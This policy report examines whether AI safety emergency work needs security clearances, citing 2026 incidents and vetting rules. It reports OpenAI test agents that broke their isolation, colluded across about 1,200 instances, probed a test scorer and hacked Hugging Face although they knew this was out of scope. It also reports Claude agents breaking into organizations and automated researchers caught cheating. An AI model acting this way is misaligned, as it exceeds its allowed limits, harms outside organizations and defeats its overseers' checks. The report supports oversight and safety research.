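| Retraining the model | Weights, training code and data, tests that detect the bad behavior | The company, or anyone if the weights are public | Test questions or training data from the government |
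| Interpreting its internals | Weights, and enough computing power to run them | The company, or anyone if the weights are public | Weights trained on classified data |
| Monitoring deployed systems | Live records of what models and users are doing | The company, its cloud providers and its customers | Activity on classified networks; some descriptions of threats |
| Securing the weights | Network designs, access records, known weaknesses | The company and its security contractors | Intelligence about foreign hackers and their methods |
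| Deciding on a pause | Evidence of danger, the state of the safeguards, the speed of progress | Mostly the company | Results of classified tests; intelligence about foreign AI programs |

Classified information is most clearly useful for securing model weights. A security engineer can find and fix weaknesses in her company's network without government help. But if an intelligence agency knows which weakness foreign spies plan to exploit, she would want to fix that one first. The agency might be able to tell her to replace a particular piece of equipment without explaining why. If even that would expose a source, someone at the company needs a clearance.

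Deciding whether to pause depends on several kinds of evidence, and companies have shown outsiders much of it. In March 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI models and their risks, published a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted copy of the report, along with other materials.

METR later spent 11 weeks studying how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, including work on unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic shared internal test scores and let METR interview its researchers. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot from the public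 version. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

That is the kind of evidence a company needs to decide whether to slow down. A government considering a national pause would also want to know how close foreign developers were, and its best information about them might well be classified.

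### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by running programs and reading the results. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed it publicly on July 21.

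OpenAI's staff reconstructed what the agents had done, and CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped check their findings. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face had already started its own reconstruction using open-source models when OpenAI contacted it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined the agents' behavior and reasoning, which is the part of the investigation closest to alignment research.

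Only three outsiders worked on that part. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

#### The records

The investigators worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and from a set of transcripts that eventually numbered about 1,300. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

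The investigators needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. On the first, they started with about 80, asked for more, and received roughly 200 others. They suspected that most of the relevant activity was still missing. OpenAI ran a similar check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, the company supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

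The investigators checked the final set by picking 100 messages at random and searching for the agent that wrote each one. They traced 93 to an exact action and believed they had found the author of six more. Since many transcripts were missing small parts, they estimated they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board.

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't query the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This ruled out experiments on the model's internals, which might have helped explain why it behaved as it did.

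#### The terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI set the dates and asked for one of the questions. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, how to correct it, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

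METR took no payment, but the investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. According to a statement at the front of their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it.

These terms left OpenAI with a lot of influence. The investigators also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, the report is better evidence about what the agents did than about how well OpenAI handled the incident.

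#### The schedule

The two sides reached their agreement on July 29, and the investigators started work at OpenAI that evening. They returned on August 5 and 6 and again on August 15 and 16, sending OpenAI new drafts between visits. They published on August 26, four weeks after they began.

If the transcripts had been classified, ordinary clearance procedures would have made this schedule impossible. A final decision takes months, and even the average 24-day wait for a preliminary one would have delayed the start until August 22.

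But METR's work depends on long-standing relationships with AI companies, and OpenAI might not have admitted an unknown university researcher the same evening. Companies have reason to check outsiders. METR (2026) reported that someone had stolen a key one of its researchers used to run a partner company's models.

#### What the investigators and OpenAI published

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the same day as METR and Redwood's 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly interested in how the automated scorer for their test worked, and less in stealing the answers. They usually recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside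 their task, but this rarely stopped them.

These findings would be useful to anyone trying to retrain the models. They suggest that the agents knew the limits and went past them anyway, so clearer instructions alone might not help much. Researchers learned this from a company's records and didn't need a secret source.

OpenAI's report covers more of the repair work, including plans for stronger containment of agents, monitoring of their chains of thought, changes to training, and a more centralized response to incidents. The company's own staff have to do most of this because they control the systems and the training code.

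#### Whether any step needed classified information

Nobody involved has publicly identified a step that needed classified information. The investigators say most of their redactions were for intellectual property reasons. For example, their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the other passages.

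The investigators had already seen the material that these redactions hid from readers. Classification would have kept an uncleared investigator from reading it at all. It is unclear whether any of the three has a clearance, but the work they describe didn't require one.

The amount of material was a bigger problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. Those agents made mistakes and tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The reading agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

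OpenAI had missed earlier signs in its own records. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected system offline. Testing resumed on July 7, and the events that led to the attack began the next day. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet understand how significant the communication between the agents was. A good alignment researcher who looked at those logs in June might have helped more than any classified report.

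### Anthropic's hacking incidents

Anthropic also investigated its own models before bringing in METR. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during hacking tests with unintended internet access. It had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases.

The search missed some transcripts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* reports that Anthropic came across another set in August, while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The outside investigation therefore led to a useful discovery before METR had seen the records.

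Anthropic attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. One was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was "recklessness", a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence for this diagnosis came from transcripts and from Anthropic's questions to the model. When asked about the January case, the model answered 79% of the time that the system it had attacked was a target built for the exercise. Otherwise it answered that the machine was real but still part of the exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It never answered that the victim was probably an unrelated organization. A model's explanation of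 its own behavior isn't very reliable, so this supports the diagnosis without proving it.

Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. As in the OpenAI case, the main records were transcripts that the company could hand over on its own authority.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Explaining a failure doesn't fix it, and the Hugging Face agreement left out retraining. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program and elsewhere, is better evidence about fixing failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success without doing what the user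 wants).

#### How the experiment worked

The automated researchers ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, five of them worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. Other agents first surveyed the published research.
2. Each automated researcher chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring agent read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for instance by using test data or copying behavior from a more capable model.
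4. The researcher trained a small model with the method for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the researchers used the results to plan their next attempts.

The score for each test measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training had closed. If perfect is 1, the calculation is:

(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

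A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap, or 0.3 of a possible 0.4. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each failure using the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

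#### What the automated researchers achieved

According to Anthropic, the automated researchers improved the models on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top methods also helped on tests the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the automated researchers closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while methods from six human researchers averaged 20%.

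The comparison was unfair to the humans because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The automated researchers' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead probably came from luck in the scoring. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as direct. Their monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the automated researchers' work, and they excluded those cases.

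*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* was later retitled to drop "reliably" and add "well-characterized". The change seems right, because the method needs a test that can detect the problem. In a crisis, a model might have a new problem that nobody knows how to measure, and the automated researchers would then have no score to improve.

#### What information the study used

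The main experiment used small models with public weights and public tests. Anthropic has also released the software that runs the automated researchers. So a university group with enough computing power and a subscription to a capable model could do much of this work without a clearance, or even access to a company's unreleased model.

A follow-up experiment did need company material, because Anthropic controlled the weights of both versions of Opus 4.8 involved. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for ways to correct an early version that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 methods, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The researchers trained for and measured only the ten chosen failures, so the result doesn't mean that a few days of automated work can replace normal alignment training.

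The same design might let uncleared people help with a problem that only a classified test can detect. The automated researchers never saw the main test questions, because a separate program ran the test and sent back scores. A cleared team could run a classified test the same way and return only the total score. But after 150 attempts, small changes in the total might start to reveal what was in the test. Officials would have to limit how often they reported a score or how precise it was, and either limit would slow retraining.

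### Incidents on government systems

Some of the AI incidents in 2026 involved government systems, including US government websites and the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed the US sites.

An investigation of this kind draws on the company's transcripts of what its agents did and the government's logs of the system they reached. Hugging Face could share its records with anyone, but a US agency can classify its logs, or its analysis of a weakness, if disclosing them would damage national security. Official investigators might also compare the activity with intelligence about foreign hackers. It is unclear whether investigators used classified information in either government case.

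Most logs from ordinary public websites would probably be unclassified. The Medicare portal raises a different problem, because health records are private even when they are unrelated to national security. Australia also has its own secrecy rules, and an American clearance doesn't by itself give access to Australian government records.

An uncleared alignment researcher could still study the agents' behavior from the company's side. She might be able to tell from the transcripts alone what the agents were trying to do and whether they realized that the site belonged to a government. She would be less able to judge how much damage the agents had done, but a security team inside the agency could work on that separately.

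This division would no longer work if an agent had copied classified information into its transcript. Leaked information stays classified, so the company would have to isolate the transcript, and uncleared employees could no longer read it. If the agent had shared the information with hundreds of other agents, as OpenAI's agents shared files in July, the company might have to close off a large part of its records until cleared people had reviewed them.

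Criminal investigations could also restrict access to evidence. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of hacking by AI agents files a complaint. That overstates the duty in the United States, where prosecutors can decline cases, but a serious attack on a government would probably lead to an investigation. Prosecutors might then keep evidence confidential without classifying it. Outside researchers would need the prosecutors' permission to see it, and a security clearance wouldn't help them get that permission.

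### Hidden work and larger emergencies

Published investigations make safety work look more open than it is, because classified investigations seldom become public. If an intelligence agency investigated the Hugging Face attack, it probably would not have said so, and OpenAI might not have been free to mention it. The lack of a public report is therefore very weak evidence that there was no classified investigation.

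It is much better evidence about what METR and Redwood needed. Wijk and colleagues describe their records, how they checked them and where they remained unsure. An agency might have information that would change their conclusions, but they explained a good deal of the agents' behavior without it.

The incidents of 2026 were also much smaller than the crisis this report considers. By the time the outside investigators arrived, OpenAI had begun containing the attack and had identified the models responsible. In a worse emergency, a researcher might have to work while a model was still causing harm, on a system that a foreign government had stolen or tampered with. She might need intelligence that would not have helped in July.

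Even in July, it took time to learn who was responsible for the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that OpenAI's models were probably involved. If the agents had belonged to a secretive foreign developer, an intelligence agency might have had to identify it.

Most of the work would probably remain open to researchers without clearances, mainly because companies have the weights, logs and training code that researchers need, as well as the people who built the model. An agency with all the relevant classified information still couldn't explain the model's behavior without them. A larger crisis would produce more logs and involve more models, but most of this material would still belong to companies.

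Classified information could still save investigators a lot of time. If an intelligence report identified the website that a foreign service had used to plant harmful training data, a tip from a colleague with a clearance might reduce months of searching to an afternoon.

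## Background checks for restricted but unclassified work

A researcher who needs no classified information may still have to wait to start. AI companies check outsiders before showing them model weights, and federal agencies check nearly everyone they hire. Separate rules cover sensitive government information that isn't classified, and technology that companies or universities share with foreign nationals. None of these rules by itself requires a security clearance.

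| Barrier | What triggers it | Who decides | Usual time | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company checks | Access to a company's models, records or offices | The company | No official figures; same day for people it knows well | The company can skip most checks |
| Public-trust investigation | A federal job whose holder could do significant harm | The hiring agency | Months in full; first checks average 11 to 24 days | The agency can often let the person start after the first checks |
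| Controlled unclassified information | Access to government information that a law or policy protects | The agency or person holding it | No set time | The agency can waive some rules |
| Export rules on sharing | Showing controlled technology to a foreign national | Usually the Commerce Department | Up to 90 days for a license | The department can speed up an application |

### Company checks

An AI company decides whom it lets into its systems. METR's investigators started work at OpenAI on the evening the two reached an agreement, but they had a long-standing relationship with the company. Someone the company didn't know would probably have to sign a nondisclosure agreement and let it check her identity, past jobs and criminal record, which could take from a day to a few weeks.

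*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes a much stricter system with five levels of access. People at the lowest level go through baseline checks, while people at the top two levels are interviewed, as are their references. Two people must approve critical operations on the most sensitive models. The standard calls this the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance program, but says companies may still need the government's help.

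Companies don't have access to intelligence agencies' records. An applicant who secretly works for a foreign government may have a real degree, good references and no convictions. Companies have responded by hiring former intelligence officers, at salaries mostly from $200,000 to about $500,000, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. These recruits know how spies approach their targets, but they can no longer search their old agencies' files.

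### Public-trust investigations

If the researcher joins a federal agency, the agency has to decide whether her character and past conduct make her suitable for the job. It rates each job by how much harm the holder could do. Jobs with a moderate or high rating are called public trust positions, and they require a deeper investigation even if the holder never sees classified information. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, covers both these decisions and security clearances.

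The government's published times don't separate public-trust cases from clearances. The best guide is the 11- and 24-day averages for preliminary determinations, since a favorable one is often enough for someone to begin unclassified work.

So the investigation would rarely be the main delay, because the first checks can happen during the months that federal hiring usually takes anyway.

### Controlled unclassified information

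In 2010, President Obama created a single category, controlled unclassified information (CUI), for sensitive government information that isn't classified. It covers information that the government holds, or that others hold or produce for it, if a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects it. An agency's notes on a weakness in a power company's software might qualify. A company's own logs don't qualify if they stay on its own systems and it didn't create them for the government, but a copy it sends to an agency may become CUI.

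To see controlled unclassified information (CUI), a researcher generally needs a lawful government purpose, meaning a reason connected with work the government has authorized. No general rule requires a background investigation, but agencies can mark some documents for federal employees only or bar foreign nationals from seeing them.

A researcher's computer may be a bigger obstacle than her background check. Organizations outside government usually have to keep controlled unclassified information (CUI) on systems that meet a federal security standard, and a university laboratory could need months to build one. If time is short, a federal agency could lend her a laptop or have her work in its offices.

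The CUI rules also let the head of an agency waive many of the normal procedures in an emergency, when following them would cause an unacceptable delay, for information in the agency's control. A waiver can't override a statute, so laws on medical privacy or trade secrets would still apply.

### Showing technology to foreign nationals

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Describing it in conversation can also count. The rules treat permanent residents and people with asylum or refugee status like citizens, so they mainly affect people on work and student visas.

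Export control rules don't cover published research, or fundamental research that a university intends to publish, so much alignment research is exempt. A company's unpublished code may not be exempt, and whether sharing it with a researcher requires a license depends on the technology and the researcher's country. It is unclear whether the 2026 export controls on two of Anthropic's models affected the company's foreign employees.

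A 1995 executive order gives agencies up to 90 days to settle a license application, but the time an applicant takes to answer questions may not count toward that limit. The Commerce Department can process an urgent application faster. Meanwhile, the company could have the researcher work only on material that needs no license, if its lawyers can quickly agree on which material qualifies.

These rules could affect many people in a surge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Some Trump administration officials consider employing Chinese nationals a security weakness, so they may not want to hurry those licenses.

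### Vetting at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute does much of the same testing as its American counterpart, and it publishes the vetting requirements for its jobs. The department responsible for a job sets the vetting level, according to the British government's *National security vetting*, last updated in 2024. Four levels matter here:

| Level | Main checks | UK residence usually needed, in the institute's notices | Official target in 2023 |
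|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, job history, unspent convictions | None stated | None found |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Adds a questionnaire, spent convictions and MI5 records | 2 years | 85% within 25 days |
| Security Check (SC) | Adds credit and financial history | 2 or 5 years | 85% within 25 days |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Adds a full review of finances, and interviews with the applicant and referees | 5 or 10 years | 85% within 95 days |

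The baseline standard is not formally a clearance. SC allows regular access to SECRET material and DV to TOP SECRET.

#### What the job notices demand

The requirements vary a lot from job to job. *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, a notice copied by WeAreDevelopers, was for a researcher on safeguards for openly published models. It required only the baseline check, with a strong preference for people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC). *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a notice reproduced by IT Jobs Watch, required Security Check (SC) clearance and a willingness to go through Developed Vetting (DV).

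A more recent notice, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, had a deadline of September 6, 2026. Appointment was conditional on completing SC, and the successful candidate would also have to go through DV. Candidates didn't need an existing clearance because the institute would sponsor them. The job involves testing AI models that design proteins and other biological molecules, using evidence such as published results and biological datasets. Much of that work could probably be unclassified, but the team also plans to work more closely with the security services, which may explain the requirement.

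The AI Security Institute's residence rules are inconsistent. Its *Careers* page lists two years or more for SC and at least ten for DV, but the chem-bio notice lists five years for SC, and another of the institute's notices lists around five for DV. A scientist who moved to London three years ago would meet the usual SC rule on the careers page but not the one in the chem-bio notice.

These rules concern residence rather than citizenship. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, so a foreign researcher who has lived in Britain long enough may be able to get a clearance. In the United States, non-citizens ordinarily can't get one. But a British citizen who has spent the past six years at a company in San Francisco might fail the residence test. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research institute, accepts residence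 in any NATO country for its defense and security work, which would help such an applicant.

#### How long British vetting takes

UK Security Vetting, the government's central vetting service, has had serious backlogs. It handled an average of 164,700 CTC and SC requests and 17,900 DV requests a year from 2018–19, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). The National Audit Office found that, at the worst point in 2022, the service completed only 15% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and only 7% of DV cases within the 95-day target.

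The service later cleared its backlog. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that the service was meeting its targets (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). He refused to give detailed figures, so outsiders can't check how fast it is or whether the 2023 targets still apply. The Home Office tells its applicants that 75% of clearances take no more than 38 calendar days. The Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* warns that DV can take more than six months.

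Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA, reports that its lowest clearance took 19 days in 2025–26 and the next level took 53. By late November 2026, the averages for the previous 12 months had risen to 21 and 70 days.

British departments can ask for priority treatment for up to 3% of their background check requests, so a department that sends in 300 a year could speed up nine. That might be enough for a small emergency team, but ministers would have to lift the limit to bring in hundreds of scientists.

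#### Starting before vetting ends

The candidate for the chem-bio job has to pass SC before the institute appoints her. The notice suggests that she could then start while her DV continues. *SC*, the government's guidance pack for applicants, advises people not to resign from their current jobs until they have a decision. A scientist who follows this advice may wait a month for SC and then work three months' notice, so her notice period would delay her start more than the vetting.

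British policy allows someone who has passed only the baseline check to see SECRET material in exceptional cases, under supervision and with written authorization from the security team. In a crisis, the institute could use this exception to let a scientist who needed a single SECRET document start sooner. It could give her unclassified work without the exception.

But officials may hesitate to use exceptions after the Mandelson affair. The government announced Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington before his vetting was complete. In 2026 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee said nobody should receive a public appointment before getting the necessary clearance. The government also suspended the Foreign Office's power to override vetting recommendations (Romeo, 2026, *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB*). These changes respond to a political appointment and may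 never affect scientists at the institute, but a security officer who let someone start before being cleared would now be taking a bigger risk with their own career.

### Whether access rules could become a clearance requirement

Executive Order 14409 requires only "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure when the government gets early access to a model, according to the Federal Register text. It doesn't specify a type of background check or a time limit for one. A company and an agency could agree on a short list of people who sign nondisclosure agreements, or require everyone on the list to hold a Top Secret clearance.

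NSPM-11 directed the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies by October 3, 2026, to protect the most advanced AI from theft. According to the White House text, these partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". It is unclear whether any company has received this help.

The most useful help would probably be a search of intelligence records. An agency could tell a company whether it had concerns about an applicant without revealing why. This would give the company something like the MI5 check in a British CTC, and the applicant wouldn't need a clearance. But if companies came to depend on the service, a slow agency could hold up every new researcher.

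Clearances might become the normal condition for access anyway. Officials who must judge a stranger quickly may prefer someone another agency has already investigated. Cleared staff can also move between the classified and unclassified parts of a test. And as the Federation of American Scientists points out, the order has no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early, so officials could use clearances as a simple filter.

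Companies have their own reasons to want cleared staff. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that companies without suitable vetting can't bid on classified contracts or see classified intelligence about threats to their systems. A company that had cleared some employees for these purposes might then prefer them for other sensitive tasks.

The main obstacle is the sponsorship rule. If an agency required a clearance for unclassified work, the job itself would not justify sponsoring an uncleared researcher, so the agency would have to choose from people who already had clearances.

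The UK institute's notices ask for only baseline checks in some technical jobs, which suggests that a government can avoid a blanket rule. They also make a high clearance a condition for a job that probably includes a lot of unclassified research. In the United States, the most likely outcome is a mixture in which officials want clearances for people who test models inside the NSA, while companies keep using their own checks for people who work on their premises.

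### Insider theft and the cost of delay

The security case for vetting is strong. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copies back. In its 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND recommended reducing the number of people with access to them. Surge staffing increases that number if every new recruit gets access.

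According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This is only moderately reassuring, because a successful thief would try to avoid discovery.

In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. In October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer points out that prosecutors have not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

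Export rules on foreign nationals would probably not have affected Alfozan's access, because he is a permanent US resident as well as a Saudi citizen, and the rules treat permanent residents much like US citizens. A longer background check before OpenAI hired him might not have found anything either, since a person's loyalties can change after they start work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts thorough vetting as evidence of safety but warns that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are so hard to catch.

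Limiting what each employee can access may work better than background checks. Former employees told Reuters that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI has since moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. After the arrest, researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton that AI companies needed tighter controls on what employees can see (*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, 2026).

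As an invented example, suppose a company brings in 300 people during a surge, and one in every 1,000 recruits is secretly working for a foreign government. If all 300 can copy the weights, the chance that at least one spy can do so is about 26%. Vetting that catches half the spies would lower it to about 14%. If the company skips the vetting but lets only 30 of them copy the weights, the chance is about 3%.

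The real advantage would be smaller because a spy would try hard to become one of the 30. The company should vet those 30 thoroughly and choose them from its existing staff if it can. The other 270 could start sooner, reading transcripts, writing tests, or running experiments through software that returns results without letting anyone download the weights. METR and Redwood's investigators did a good deal of work at OpenAI without direct access to its infrastructure.

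This is harder for interpretability research, which depends on detailed measurements from inside the model. A company could build tools that provide those measurements while keeping the weights on its own servers, but it would need to build and test them before the crisis. Otherwise, it might need a trusted employee to sit beside each new researcher and watch what the researcher copies.

The acceptable delay also depends on who might steal the model. An ordinary company check may be enough to keep out a careless employee or a small-time thief. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that RAND's researchers thought adequate protection for weights against the most capable governments could take many years to build. Another month of background checks would not make up for the lack of that protection. If a dangerous model would keep running during that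 month without anyone who understood the fault, a company would usually do better to admit the researcher at once and restrict what she could copy.

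## Whether a crisis would itself bring safety work under classification

Most AI safety work is open to people without clearances because private companies own the models and the records. In a serious enough crisis, officials might decide that the leading AI projects matter too much to national security to leave in private hands, and either take them over or hire the companies as defense contractors. They could then classify work they have no power to classify today, and researchers who could have started within days might have to wait months for a clearance.

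For a crisis to bring safety work under classification, officials would first have to conclude that advanced AI is decisive for national security. They would then have to take control of the leading projects or fund them, which would give them the legal power to classify the work. Finally, they would have to use that power on alignment research as well as on weapons and hacking.

All four of these steps happening may be unlikely even if each one is fairly likely. For example, if each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all four is about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70% is invented, and a frightening enough event could make every step more likely at once.

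### The prediction of a government project

A well-known version of the argument appears in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. This was mainly a forecast, though he also thought a government project was the least bad option.

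Much of his case is about theft. He thinks a private company probably can't protect its weights from a foreign government that makes stealing them its top priority. In his forecast, a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site. They go through "extreme vetting", accept constant monitoring, and work in a SCIF, an accredited room for handling compartmented intelligence.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or through a joint venture that the companies join more or less voluntarily. He doesn't think it has to nationalize them outright. The trigger might be an AI system that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside AI companies. He compares the likely reaction to the spring of 2020, when the United States went from largely ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks,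 and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a leading AI company called OpenBrain has a Defense Department contract. In May 2027, the contract requires everyone who works on the company's models to get a security clearance within two months. Officials speed up the process, and most employees get their clearances in time. Some non-Americans and people with suspect political views lose their roles. So do some people who sympathize with AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers.

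The contract in the scenario covers everyone who works on the models, even if their tasks involve no secrets. Safety researchers could therefore end up needing clearances without anyone deciding that alignment research should be classified. The two-month deadline would be hard to meet at the current pace of vetting. The scenario is fiction, so it is weak evidence that this will happen, but it shows that an ordinary contract might be enough to create the need for clearances.

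### Government contracts without a single project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that AI development won't inevitably merge into one project. Rising training costs favor fewer projects, but not necessarily a single one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue equally and each cover its costs. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government to be heavily involved, but it could work through defense contracts and partnerships with several companies.

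They also think a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, although they are very uncertain. A single project would have no Western rivals with the expertise and motivation to expose its mistakes. Companies publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their competitors, and a single project would lose that incentive. It might be easier to defend against theft but would be a more tempting target, and they see no reason why the government couldn't help secure several companies instead.

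This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner's claim that the leading companies will merge. It gives less reason to think that safety researchers could work without clearances, because the government could sign defense contracts with five competing companies and classify work at all five.

To limit a central project's power, Forethought suggests letting it do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and making it share its models with private companies. This could make access harder, because much of the safety testing would then happen inside the project, and outside testers would need clearances if the project were secret. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a collaboration between governments instead. Such a project would need a way to admit foreign researchers.

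A defense contract also doesn't make everything a company does secret. Aschenbrenner points out that Boeing built bombers for the military and later used the technology in the 707 airliner. Today it can sell stealth fighters only to the government, but it develops and sells civilian jets freely. An AI company could work the same way, with some staff on a classified military model and others on a commercial one.

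This separation may be harder with AI than with aircraft, because a company's military and commercial models may share most of their weights and training code, whereas a civilian jet and a fighter are different machines. Officials might decide that trying to keep the two kinds of model apart is too risky and require clearances across the company.

### How physicists hid their work on fission

The closest precedent for a whole field keeping its results secret is nuclear fission research, where physicists moved to restrict publication long before the government did. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about an atomic bomb since the 1930s. In March 1939, he, Enrico Fermi and others at Columbia University found that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which made a chain reaction possible. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how Szilard tried to keep such results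 out of print.

Fermi hated the idea but agreed to go along with the majority. Szilard and his friends won promises of cooperation from leading British physicists and from a laboratory in Washington. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted everyone would keep to the pact, and a mistaken news release had led them to think Americans had already announced the main result. In April they published their estimate of the number of neutrons, and this led to official research programs in Britain and Germany.

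The US government was slow to impose secrecy. When Szilard raised the issue with its uranium committee in April 1940, the only response was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

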